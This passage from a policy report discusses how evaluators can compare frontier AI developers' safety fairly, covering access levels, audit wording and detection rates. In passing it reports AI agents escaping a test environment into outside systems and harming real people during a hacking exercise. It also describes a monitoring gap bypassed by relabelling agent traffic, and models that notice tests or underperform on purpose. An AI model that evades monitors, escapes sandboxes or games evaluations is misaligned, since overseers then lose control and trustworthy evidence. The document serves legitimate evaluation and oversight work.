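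| Whether a developer may relax a safeguard because of a competitor | Both developers' models and safeguards | Comparison of two, and the total | The developer and whoever checks its claim |

### Rules that require a comparison

Several developers' safety frameworks refer to comparisons with competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found such references, explicit or implicit, from at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The comparisons concern *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, which here is what competitors have already released.

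The wording varied widely. Amazon asked only whether a model helped attackers more than other publicly available research or tools. OpenAI's clause was the most explicit. It allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information supporting its claim.

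The reasoning has some force, because if a terrorist can already get help from one model, strict safeguards on an equally capable model may prevent very little. But Williams and colleagues point out that before relying on this, a developer has to establish that the competitor's model has the dangerous ability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the developer's own safeguards would leave total risk about the same.

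Unequal evidence can cause errors in the first two steps. Developers may exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep their safeguards confidential, which makes a competitor look both more capable and less protected than it is. B could easily conclude from C's lack of safety documents that C has no safeguards, and then relax its own. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation should prevent this, since missing documents don't confirm anything, but none of the frameworks described how the developer would get that confirmation.

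The third step is harder still. For misuse, total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, risk probably grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. For loss of control, the brief suggests that having two models with a 1% risk each could double the probability compared with having one. That is almost right if the risks are independent (1.99%) and too high if they share causes. However, escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, increasing the harm.

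Small increases in risk can add up even if every developer judges its own correctly. If the three developers with risks of 1%, 2% and 5% each accept one more percentage point, the total risk rises from 7.8% to 10.6%, assuming the risks are independent. A clause based on total risk therefore requires somebody to track the total, which a comparison between two developers doesn't provide. Stelling and colleagues also concluded that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively.

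Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the version in force from July 2026 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has committed to following those recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It says its previous policy committed it to keeping risk at acceptable levels whatever others did, but Williams and colleagues quote an exception from the May 2025 version under which it might have lowered its safeguards.

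Under the new arrangement, good evidence about competitors can trigger the commitment to stronger protection, so a secretive competitor can keep it from ever applying. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI preferred honesty about these limits to promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The EU's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model is worded much more strictly than the competitor clauses it resembles. The test is part of the Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission has confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The test compares one model version with another, the "safe reference model", on one risk at a time, such as cyberattacks or loss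 of control.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must have "sufficient visibility" into it and no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. To count as similarly safe or safer, the new model must meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference, for example in its safeguards or behavioural tendencies, that could be expected to raise the risk materially. In addition, the developer must leave a wide enough safety margin for what it doesn't know.

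Anyone applying the test should work from the official PDF, because the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* words the last two conditions slightly differently.

The visibility requirement nearly rules out using a competitor's model as the reference. The Code assumes that developers have enough visibility into their own models, but it assumes this for another developer's model only if they have everything they would need for a full risk assessment, including the weights. B could hardly meet that standard for A's unreleased model, and even a downloadable model may come with too little information about its training. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that the clause is meant for the smaller models in a developer's own family, which can rely on the assessment of the largest.

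Passing the test also reduces what outsiders can learn. The developer no longer has to arrange independent external testing of the model for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access to it after release. A later evaluator may find little evidence about a model because its developer had already judged it safe.

The Code does allow a comparison with competitors on security. A developer need not follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. But the clause does not specify which capabilities count, and a model that is weaker overall could still be better at hacking than any model available for download.

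### Whether to name developers

For a public report on total risk, naming developers is optional, and evaluators disagree about whether to do it. One consideration is the trade-off Shlegeris described between pressuring developers and keeping them willing to share private information. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Evidence detailed enough to be useful will often identify the developer, so Cotra's approach makes pooling difficult. The two positions are not direct opposites, however, and Shlegeris credits conversations with Cotra and Paul Christiano for most of his ideas on the subject.

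Comparing developers plausibly puts pressure on them, but there is little evidence that it does. The Future of Life Institute has graded companies by name in successive editions, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have stayed on top, which could happen whether the grades pushed every company to improve or changed nothing. xAI stopped answering the institute's survey, so a poor grade doesn't reliably make a company more cooperative. Any pressure is also to improve whatever the evaluator scores, which may be disclosure rather than risk. An evaluator can also press a company in private. In METR's pilot, each company received its own confidential report alongside the public one, according to Neal & Leroy, METR's legal adviser for the pilot.

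There is somewhat better evidence that comparison gives developers more reason not to share information. METR stated after its pooled pilot that the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Anthropic redacted much more of METR's later report on Anthropic's research speed, but the subject was commercially sensitive, so the difference may have little to do with naming. Anthropic also gave METR very deep access for that report, knowing that it would name the company. Developers evidently will give deep access to an evaluator that names them. It is unknown whether they would do the same for one that ranks them against competitors, because none of the assessments described above combined deep access with a named ranking. Developers' reluctance to share would also matter less if a law or contract required access.

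Cotra expects three benefits from publishing evidence. Companies could learn each other's methods in enough detail to try them, which is hard for competitors to arrange privately. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could join the debate about safety standards. And readers could judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

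The last of these seems the most secure, and it matters more as developers begin to hire their own auditors. The other two depend on how much an evaluator can publish. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time prevent full transparency. METR's report on the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which she worked on, included an appendix on methods but not the team's prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can. That is easier to believe of a report on a single incident than of a judgement about a whole company. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't create well-founded trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. Cotra would presumably reply that the science of loss of control is too young for anyone to defer to experts' private judgement, and she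 has a good case on that risk.

Pooling can fail to keep developers anonymous when the group is small. If an evaluator reports that exactly one of companies A, B and C has a serious security flaw, and A and B each know that they don't have it, each can narrow it down to the other two companies. By sharing what they know, A and B can identify C. An evaluator that promises anonymity should explain this limit before developers agree to take part.

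Evaluators can also name developers for some findings and not others. A and B might share private evidence on condition that nobody can trace it to them. C has shared nothing, so the evaluator has no duty to keep it anonymous, but naming only C would make it look like the only developer with problems. It would be fairer to test all three developers' public products in the same way, publish those results by name, and pool only the findings from confidential evidence.

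## Matching each conclusion to the access behind it

An evaluator that tests every developer's public product in the same way can fairly publish those findings side by side. Most of its other evidence will be uneven. If it has spent weeks inside developer A but seen only developer C's public product, a conclusion it can defend about A may be a guess about C. It needs to record the access it had to each developer and show readers how much access lies behind each conclusion. It also has to allow for finding more faults where it searched more deeply.

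### Recording access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time.

Access to the model can be *black-box*, *grey-box* or *white-box*. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model requests and reads its replies, and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and may let the evaluator train the model further on new data. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change all the internal calculations. The evaluator has less than black-box access to developer C's model, because the evaluator can't test it before release.

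Deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability (a *false negative*). On a commercial product, usage limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics, and filters interfere with testing unless the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse requests. Even with that version, a black-box evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible requests, so its findings depend heavily on which ones it thinks of. An evaluator that can train the model further can find abilities that prompts alone did not bring out. Deeper access sometimes helps the developer too, since an evaluator with more time and context can rerun a test that overstated a danger.

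Charnock and colleagues grade how much a developer discloses about its training data, how it deploys the model, its own test results and its safeguards, rating each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal test results, minimal disclosure is an assurance from the developer, like the one OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. Comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts, which an evaluator could use to check such an assurance.

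The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they often find only obvious weaknesses.

The taxonomy combines all this into three Access Levels. Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, Level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Levels 1 and 2 require at least 20 business days, and Level 3 requires more. When the paper appeared in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

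The levels are convenient, but an evaluator should publish the details of its access as well as the level. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a project that Google supported, adopts the same three levels but sorts some kinds of access differently. The January taxonomy includes the chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in Level 1, while the later framework puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in Level 2. Two evaluators could therefore both truthfully report Level 1 access after seeing different things.

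A single level also hides differences between kinds of access. METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 fell short of Level 1, however good its access was otherwise. Plenty of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. Even an evaluator with the whole training dataset would find it very hard to detect a backdoor (hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) from outside.

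For the three fictional developers, the record might look like this.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Newest internal model, grey-box | Released model, black-box, with and without filters | Public product, filters on |
| Information | Internal test reports, incident logs, interviews | Safety report with some pages withheld | None |
| Time | 30 business days | 20 business days | 20 business days, under ordinary usage limits |
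| Requests refused | None | Internal research model | Everything beyond the public product |

Without the last row, readers can't tell whether a gap exists because the developer refused access or because the evaluator never asked for it.

### From access to assurance

An access record describes what an evaluator could access. An *assurance level* is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion, based on the auditor's access and work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers.

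| Level | Duration | Typical access | Typical methods | What the audit could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, and a few internal documents about one system | Private tests of dangerous abilities, limited attacks on safeguards, interviews about governance | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
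| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, safety documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, checking whether models underperform on purpose, comparing decisions with policy | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
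| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers, and full access for several independent teams | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Methods of evasion that nobody designing the checks had thought of |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself, but assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy people who think the company would cheat if it could, and Brundage and colleagues compare it with verifying arms-control agreements. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious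 investment began soon.

The sample audit conclusions are good examples for evaluators to follow. An AAL-1 auditor might report that, in a three-week evaluation through an API, it found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it had reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Both conclusions state what the auditor did without describing the company as safe.

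The evaluator's work on A might reach AAL-2, and its work on B might reach AAL-1. Its work on C does not reach even AAL-1, which requires some non-public information. A claim that A's safeguards are better than B's depends on both assessments, so it deserves no more confidence than the weaker one.

This affects how an evaluator should spend its money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. With $1.5 million, an evaluator could audit A at AAL-2 and one other developer at AAL-1, or audit all three at AAL-1 if all three agreed. Auditing all three would reveal less about A but would usually support a better comparison.

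### Working inside the developer

An evaluator can also work inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators do this continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A developer could refuse a request for information only if it gave the evaluator a specific reason. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

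In a March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, which then bypassed the monitoring. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with only API access would have had almost no chance of finding it.

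Signs that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals can also appear partway through training and then leave no visible trace in the released version, so outsiders who test only that version would miss them. OpenAI's o3 is an example of behavior changing during training. The rate at which it mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%.

But working in a developer's office doesn't guarantee deep access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, investigating how its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. "Embedded" is therefore too vague on its own for an access record. The Anthropic pilot had deep access, but one person could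 examine only part of one system in three weeks, and the findings provide little evidence about the rest of the company.

Giving evaluators the same access as a developer's staff will also reveal more at some developers than at others. In its four-company pilot, METR noticed that developers varied in how thoroughly they tracked their internal use of computing power. If C keeps no such records, an evaluator with staff-level access there will know less than one with staff-level access at A. The evaluator can report the missing records as a weakness of C's, but shouldn't treat the two assessments as equally deep.

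### Wording a conclusion when evidence is missing

Financial auditors often can't get all the evidence they need, and they have standard wordings for this. The rules are in an international standard, ISA 705, which South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, reproduces in *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*. An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no important errors gives an unmodified opinion. Otherwise, the opinion depends on whether the auditor has found errors or can't tell if there are any, and on whether the effects are *pervasive*, which roughly means that they go beyond specific items or could affect a large part of the accounts.

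| | Important but not pervasive | Important and pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor has found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

The Irish version, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), keeps the same three kinds of modified opinion.

An adverse opinion means the accounts are wrong, and an auditor can give one only after obtaining sufficient evidence. A disclaimer means the auditor has no opinion. An auditor can give a qualified opinion because of an error or because something couldn't be checked, so the wording has to show which. The auditor writes "except for the effects" of a matter in the first case and "except for the possible effects" in the second.

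Suppose the evaluator is judging whether each developer's safeguards match their public description. It might conclude that A's do, except for the effects of the gap it found in A's monitoring, and that B's do, except for the possible effects of the internal research model it never saw. If B does most of its work with that model, the possible effects are pervasive and the evaluator should disclaim an opinion on B. In either case, it should disclaim an opinion on C. It has no grounds for an adverse opinion on C, however suspicious C's silence looks.

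Auditors call an inability to get evidence a *scope limitation*. Under ISA 705, a refusal by management doesn't create one if the auditor can get sufficient evidence in another way. If a refusal looks likely to affect the opinion, the auditor has to ask management to reverse it and, if that fails, tell the people who oversee management, usually the board. The auditor qualifies its opinion or, in a serious case, withdraws from the audit or disclaims an opinion only if other methods have also failed. AI evaluators could copy this procedure with little effort. It would give developers a chance to reconsider and leave a record of who refused what.

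Under the standard, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole also can't give a clean opinion on one item in them, because that could weaken the disclaimer. The auditor must still describe any other problems they know about. Similarly, an evaluator that disclaims an opinion on C as a company should keep C's good test scores in a separate part of the report that deals only with public products.

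Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 as an example of established practice. But the standard supports a milder response. A refusal alone can't justify an adverse opinion, although it can affect how the auditor judges the risk of fraud and whether the auditor continues the audit.

Another standard, ISAE 3000, is closer to what an AI evaluator does because it covers assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, 2022). It distinguishes two degrees of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, for example that a developer's safeguards work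 as described. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether it found anything that suggests a serious misstatement.

Readers can easily miss this difference. "We found no evidence of a serious flaw" sounds like good news about B, but it would be equally true if the evaluator had barely looked. ISAE 3000 therefore requires even limited assurance to be likely to raise readers' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount. If an auditor can't achieve this and a qualified conclusion isn't enough, the auditor has to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw. The evaluator might reach limited assurance for B but couldn't for C.

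The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, ties its wording more directly to its access. Under its standard safeguards agreement, inspectors have access only to agreed "strategic points" within facilities the state has declared, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. If inspectors find nothing wrong, the agency concludes in its annual Safeguards Statement that the state's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

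A state can also accept an Additional Protocol, which the agency developed after the 1991 discovery that Iraq had been hiding a weapons programme. The protocol requires wider declarations and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. The IAEA draws what it calls the *broader conclusion*, that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, only for states with both agreements in force. Before drawing it, the agency must also complete its evaluation and find no sign of undeclared material or activities.

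A state without the protocol gets a narrower verdict, but not necessarily a worse one. An evaluator could likewise report that it found no serious flaw in A's internal use of AI and none in B's released model. However, hurried readers may overlook the difference between "declared" and "all". A table with separate columns for released models and internal use, with B's internal-use cell left blank, would make the difference much harder to miss.

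### Why a deeper search makes a developer look worse

Suppose developers A and B each have 20 serious problems. The evaluator works inside A and finds 80% of A's problems but only 20% of B's. It reports 16 problems at A and 4 at B, so A looks four times as bad even though both have the same number.

In medicine, this is called *surveillance bias*. *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (Bilimoria and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2013) examined whether the rate of blood clots after surgery was a good measure of a hospital's quality, using Medicare records for about 955,000 surgical patients at 2,786 American hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that looked for clots least often did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, while the quarter that looked most often did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. These clot rates were adjusted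 for differences in patients' risk.

The hospitals that scored highest on other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often than the lowest-scoring ones, yet they recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8). Patients who used the clot rate to choose a hospital might have avoided some of the best ones. This is a strong reason to distrust a count of problems without knowing how hard anyone looked for them, although the study doesn't prove that scanning caused the whole difference, because doctors also scan more when they have good reason to suspect a clot.

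Charnock and colleagues warn that if embedded assessments stay voluntary, they could expose well-intentioned AI developers to reputational and legal risks while shielding those that don't take part. Selection could also bias results in favor of participants, because developers may be more willing to invite a one-off review when they expect it to go well.

If the evaluator knows its detection rate for each developer, it can correct each count by dividing it by that rate. This gives an estimate of 20 problems for A (16 ÷ 0.8) and 20 for B (4 ÷ 0.2). The correction is unreliable when the detection rate is low, because chance then has a large effect. If the search has an independent 20% chance of finding each of B's 20 problems, it will find between one and seven of them about 96% of the time, so the corrected estimate could easily be anywhere from 5 to 35. The evaluator hasn't searched for problems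 at C, so it has no count to correct.

### What a clean search is worth

A deeper search helps a developer's reputation when it finds nothing. Suppose each developer has a 30% chance of having one particular serious flaw, before anyone looks. Call this chance *p*, and call the chance that a search would find the flaw, if it exists, *d*. If the search never reports a flaw that isn't there, the chance that the flaw exists after a clean search is

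p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

In a group of 1,000 imaginary developers, 300 have the flaw. A search like the one at A, with a detection rate of 80%, catches 240 of them and misses 60. The 700 developers without the flaw also get a clean result, so 60 of the 760 clean results, or 7.9%, are wrong. A search like the one at B, with a detection rate of 20%, misses 240, so 240 of the 940 clean results, or 25.5%, are wrong. Nobody has searched C, so its chance of having the flaw stays at 30%.

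If the evaluator writes "no serious flaw found" for both A and B, the same words describe a risk of about 8% for A and about 26% for B. B's clean result is only slightly better than having no result, as is the case for C.

These figures also show why developers might avoid deep access. Before the search, A has a 24% chance (0.3 × 0.8) of a published finding against it, while B has a 6% chance. If readers ignore access, A gains nothing from taking the extra risk, because its clean result would look the same as B's. Readers who allow for access will judge A much more favourably after a clean search. Averaged over both outcomes, their estimate for A is still 30% (0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 7.9% ≈ 30%), and the same is true for B. So deep access doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage on average, provided readers interpret the results correctly.

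The calculation assumes that all three developers start with the same chance of having the flaw. If there were good reasons to put C's starting chance at 10%, C would be less likely than B to have the flaw, even though nobody had searched C for it. C's lack of a bad record isn't such a reason, because nobody has been able to look for problems there.

### Estimating detection rates

Realistic detection rates are hard to obtain, and developers may not know their own. Anthropic, for example, reviews its training environments for features that might encourage a model to seek power. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company has not measured how well its checks work, and it acknowledges that some problematic environments got through.

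One way to estimate how often an evaluator finds flaws is to have it search for ones that someone else already knows about. A developer could plant 15 flaws in a copy of its monitoring system without telling the evaluator where they are. If the evaluator finds 12, its estimated detection rate is 80%, although with so few flaws the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones.

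A model known to be misaligned can serve the same purpose. Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment in a model called "Hacker-Opus", even though the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. This is a good reason not to assume that such tests catch nearly everything, though one miss isn't enough to calculate a rate.

Two teams can also search the same developer separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate the total number of problems, as ecologists do with animal populations. Suppose the first team finds 16 problems, the second finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10 problems, so its detection rate is about 80% and the estimated total is 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20. This works only if the teams search independently and all the problems are about equally hard to find.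 If both teams find the easy problems and miss the hard ones, their lists will overlap too much, and the estimated total will be too low.

To compare developers, evaluators may only need to know how much more one kind of access reveals than another. They could mark each of A's 16 problems with the least access that would have revealed it. METR's comment on the "highly non-obvious" monitoring flaw is an informal version of this. If B's level of access would have revealed only 4 of the 16, the fair comparison is 4 problems at A with 4 at B. Evaluators would have to guard against hindsight, since a flaw can seem easy to find once someone has found it. Having a second team search A with only the access available at B would be safer.

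Later incidents provide another check. If an incident reveals a flaw, the evaluator can ask whether it existed during an earlier search and whether that search could have found it. This evidence arrives slowly, and developers that monitor their systems well will produce more of it.

When the detection rates are uncertain, the evaluator can use ranges. Suppose it thinks its search would find 60% to 90% of flaws at A and 5% to 50% at B. If each developer had a 30% chance of having the flaw before the search, and the search finds nothing at either, the chance that the flaw remains is 4% to 15% for A and 18% to 29% for B. A's highest figure is below B's lowest, so the evaluator can rank the two on this point without knowing the exact rates.

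The same ranges don't show whether A or B has more problems. A's 16 known problems imply a total of about 18 to 27, while B's 4 imply a total of 8 to 80.

If the evaluator can't defend even a range for the share of B's problems that the search found, it can report the share at which its conclusion would change. If A has 20 problems in total, B has more when the search found fewer than a fifth of B's. Readers who know something about B can then judge whether that is likely, and the evaluator doesn't have to invent a number.

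## Making tests of different developers' models comparable

An evaluator can give every developer's model the same tasks, so test scores look easier to compare than lists of flaws. But a model's score also depends on which version the evaluator tested and when, how hard the evaluator worked to bring out the model's ability, and whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

### Choosing which version to test

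A developer's most capable model may be one that only its staff use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internally deployed models as those that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use them too. An evaluator worried about criminals misusing a developer's AI should test the version they can reach, while one worried about sabotage inside the company should test the version the staff use.

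The paper recommends that developers disclose how their internal models relate to their public ones and how the internal models score on a few public benchmarks. This would help an evaluator who has seen only B's released model judge how much more B's internal research model can do, though it wouldn't replace a test.

When a developer shares only a checkpoint from before the end of training, the evaluator can later rerun a random sample of the tasks on the launch version. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should repeat the whole test or state that the result applies only to the checkpoint.

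Safeguards can hide a model's abilities. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that reporting only tests with safeguards on makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. To compare models, the evaluator needs to test each one with its outer safeguards off, as CAISI did when it measured ability. If A supplies a version without filters and C doesn't, the evaluator can compare only the public products, with their safeguards on.

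An evaluator may also change its own testing rules. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the safeguards on Anthropic's generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls on internet access that AISI then introduced. These controls were sensible, but a model tested in November had fewer opportunities to harm outsiders than Mythos 5 had in July. Fewer such incidents in November would therefore be weak evidence of better behaviour unless AISI also retested Mythos 5 under the new rules.

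A deployed system can also change after the test. In its early lessons on evaluation, AISI suggested retesting when a developer updates a model significantly, connects it to new tools such as web search, or lets customers train it further. It also suggested retesting after outside developments, such as new software for running agents, which can make B's score out of date even if B changes nothing.

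### Rules for the assessment window

A fixed assessment window prevents some of these problems, provided the evaluator sets its rules before seeing any results. For developers A, B and C, the rules might be as follows.

1. Every developer has the same window. Anything that happens after the last day goes into the next report.
2. The evaluator tests the most capable public model that each developer offers on the first day and, where it has access, the most capable model that staff use. It compares public models with public models and internal models with internal models.
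3. Every score appears with the exact model version, its release date, the date of the test and the safeguards that were on.
4. If a developer changes the model, its tools or its filters during the window, the evaluator retests the system or labels the score as describing the earlier one.
5. The evaluator keeps its own tools, prompts and budgets the same throughout the window.

The evaluator also has to explain any gaps in its coverage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, covers only public models. Because METR has limited capacity, it sometimes publishes a measurement long after a model's release and skips some releases entirely. A model's absence from the page is therefore not evidence about its developer.

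Fixed dates let developers hold back a powerful model until after the window closes. To discourage this, the evaluator can ask each developer to state in writing, on the last day, whether it has a more capable model that the evaluator hasn't tested. Developers could answer without revealing much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already has sections on its coverage dates and on unreleased models.

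Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores for internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Reporting at every major update is important because a score can become badly out of date in 90 days.

### What a date gap is worth

METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model can complete about half the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. METR's widely shared plot showed the time horizons of the best models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If ability doubles every D months, a model that is g months newer should have a time horizon longer by a factor of

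2^(g/D).

If time horizons double every four months, a model three months newer would have a time horizon about 1.7 times as long (2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68) from the trend alone. A one-month gap corresponds to a factor of about 1.2, and a six-month gap to about 2.8. These factors depend on the period used to estimate the trend. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that slower rate, a three-month gap corresponds to a factor of about 1.4.

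These factors apply to task length. They don't mean that a newer model solves 1.7 times as many tasks or poses 1.7 times the risk.

Suppose B's model has a time horizon of 12 hours and A's, released three months later, has one of 20 hours. The release dates alone could explain the whole difference. Whether the evaluator should correct for them depends on whether B has a newer model. If it doesn't, A's model is more capable than B's best, and that extra ability belongs in any judgement of current risk. If B has a newer model that the evaluator couldn't test, the gap comes from which models were tested, and the formula gives a rough estimate of how far B's score understates what B can do now.

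Another option is to report the difference in months, as AISI does for the hacking ability of open-weight models. It found a gap of four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. This measure already accounts for release dates.

One rate of progress may not fit every developer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR used a different measure of ability, so its estimate doesn't fit directly into the formula. But if A's models double in ability every four months and B's every eight, then in three months A's improve by a factor of 1.7 and B's by only 1.3. Where possible, testing models of the same age is better than correcting for a difference in age.

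### Abilities that are harder to measure

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. This difficulty most affects comparisons between the leading developers, because existing tests can no longer distinguish well between their models.

The problem was already visible in March, when Cotra discussed METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its estimate for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. The newer model was probably better, but METR's data weren't precise enough to show whether it was slightly better or more than ten times better. Cotra explained that the model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often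 guessed how long they would take a human instead of measuring it.

METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Two developers' models could be equally good at coding but differ greatly on work like this, so a comparison that uses only automatically scored tasks may miss important differences. But open-ended tasks need human judges, who shouldn't know which developer's model produced the work they are scoring.

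An error that lengthens every model's time horizon by a similar proportion largely cancels out when models are compared. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Including failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%, and a large systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, and that could distort the doubling time as well.

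### How much effort to spend on each model

Elicitation depends on the evaluator's staff as well as on its budget and tools. Staff get better at eliciting a model's capabilities as they learn how it behaves, so a model they know well has an advantage in comparisons.

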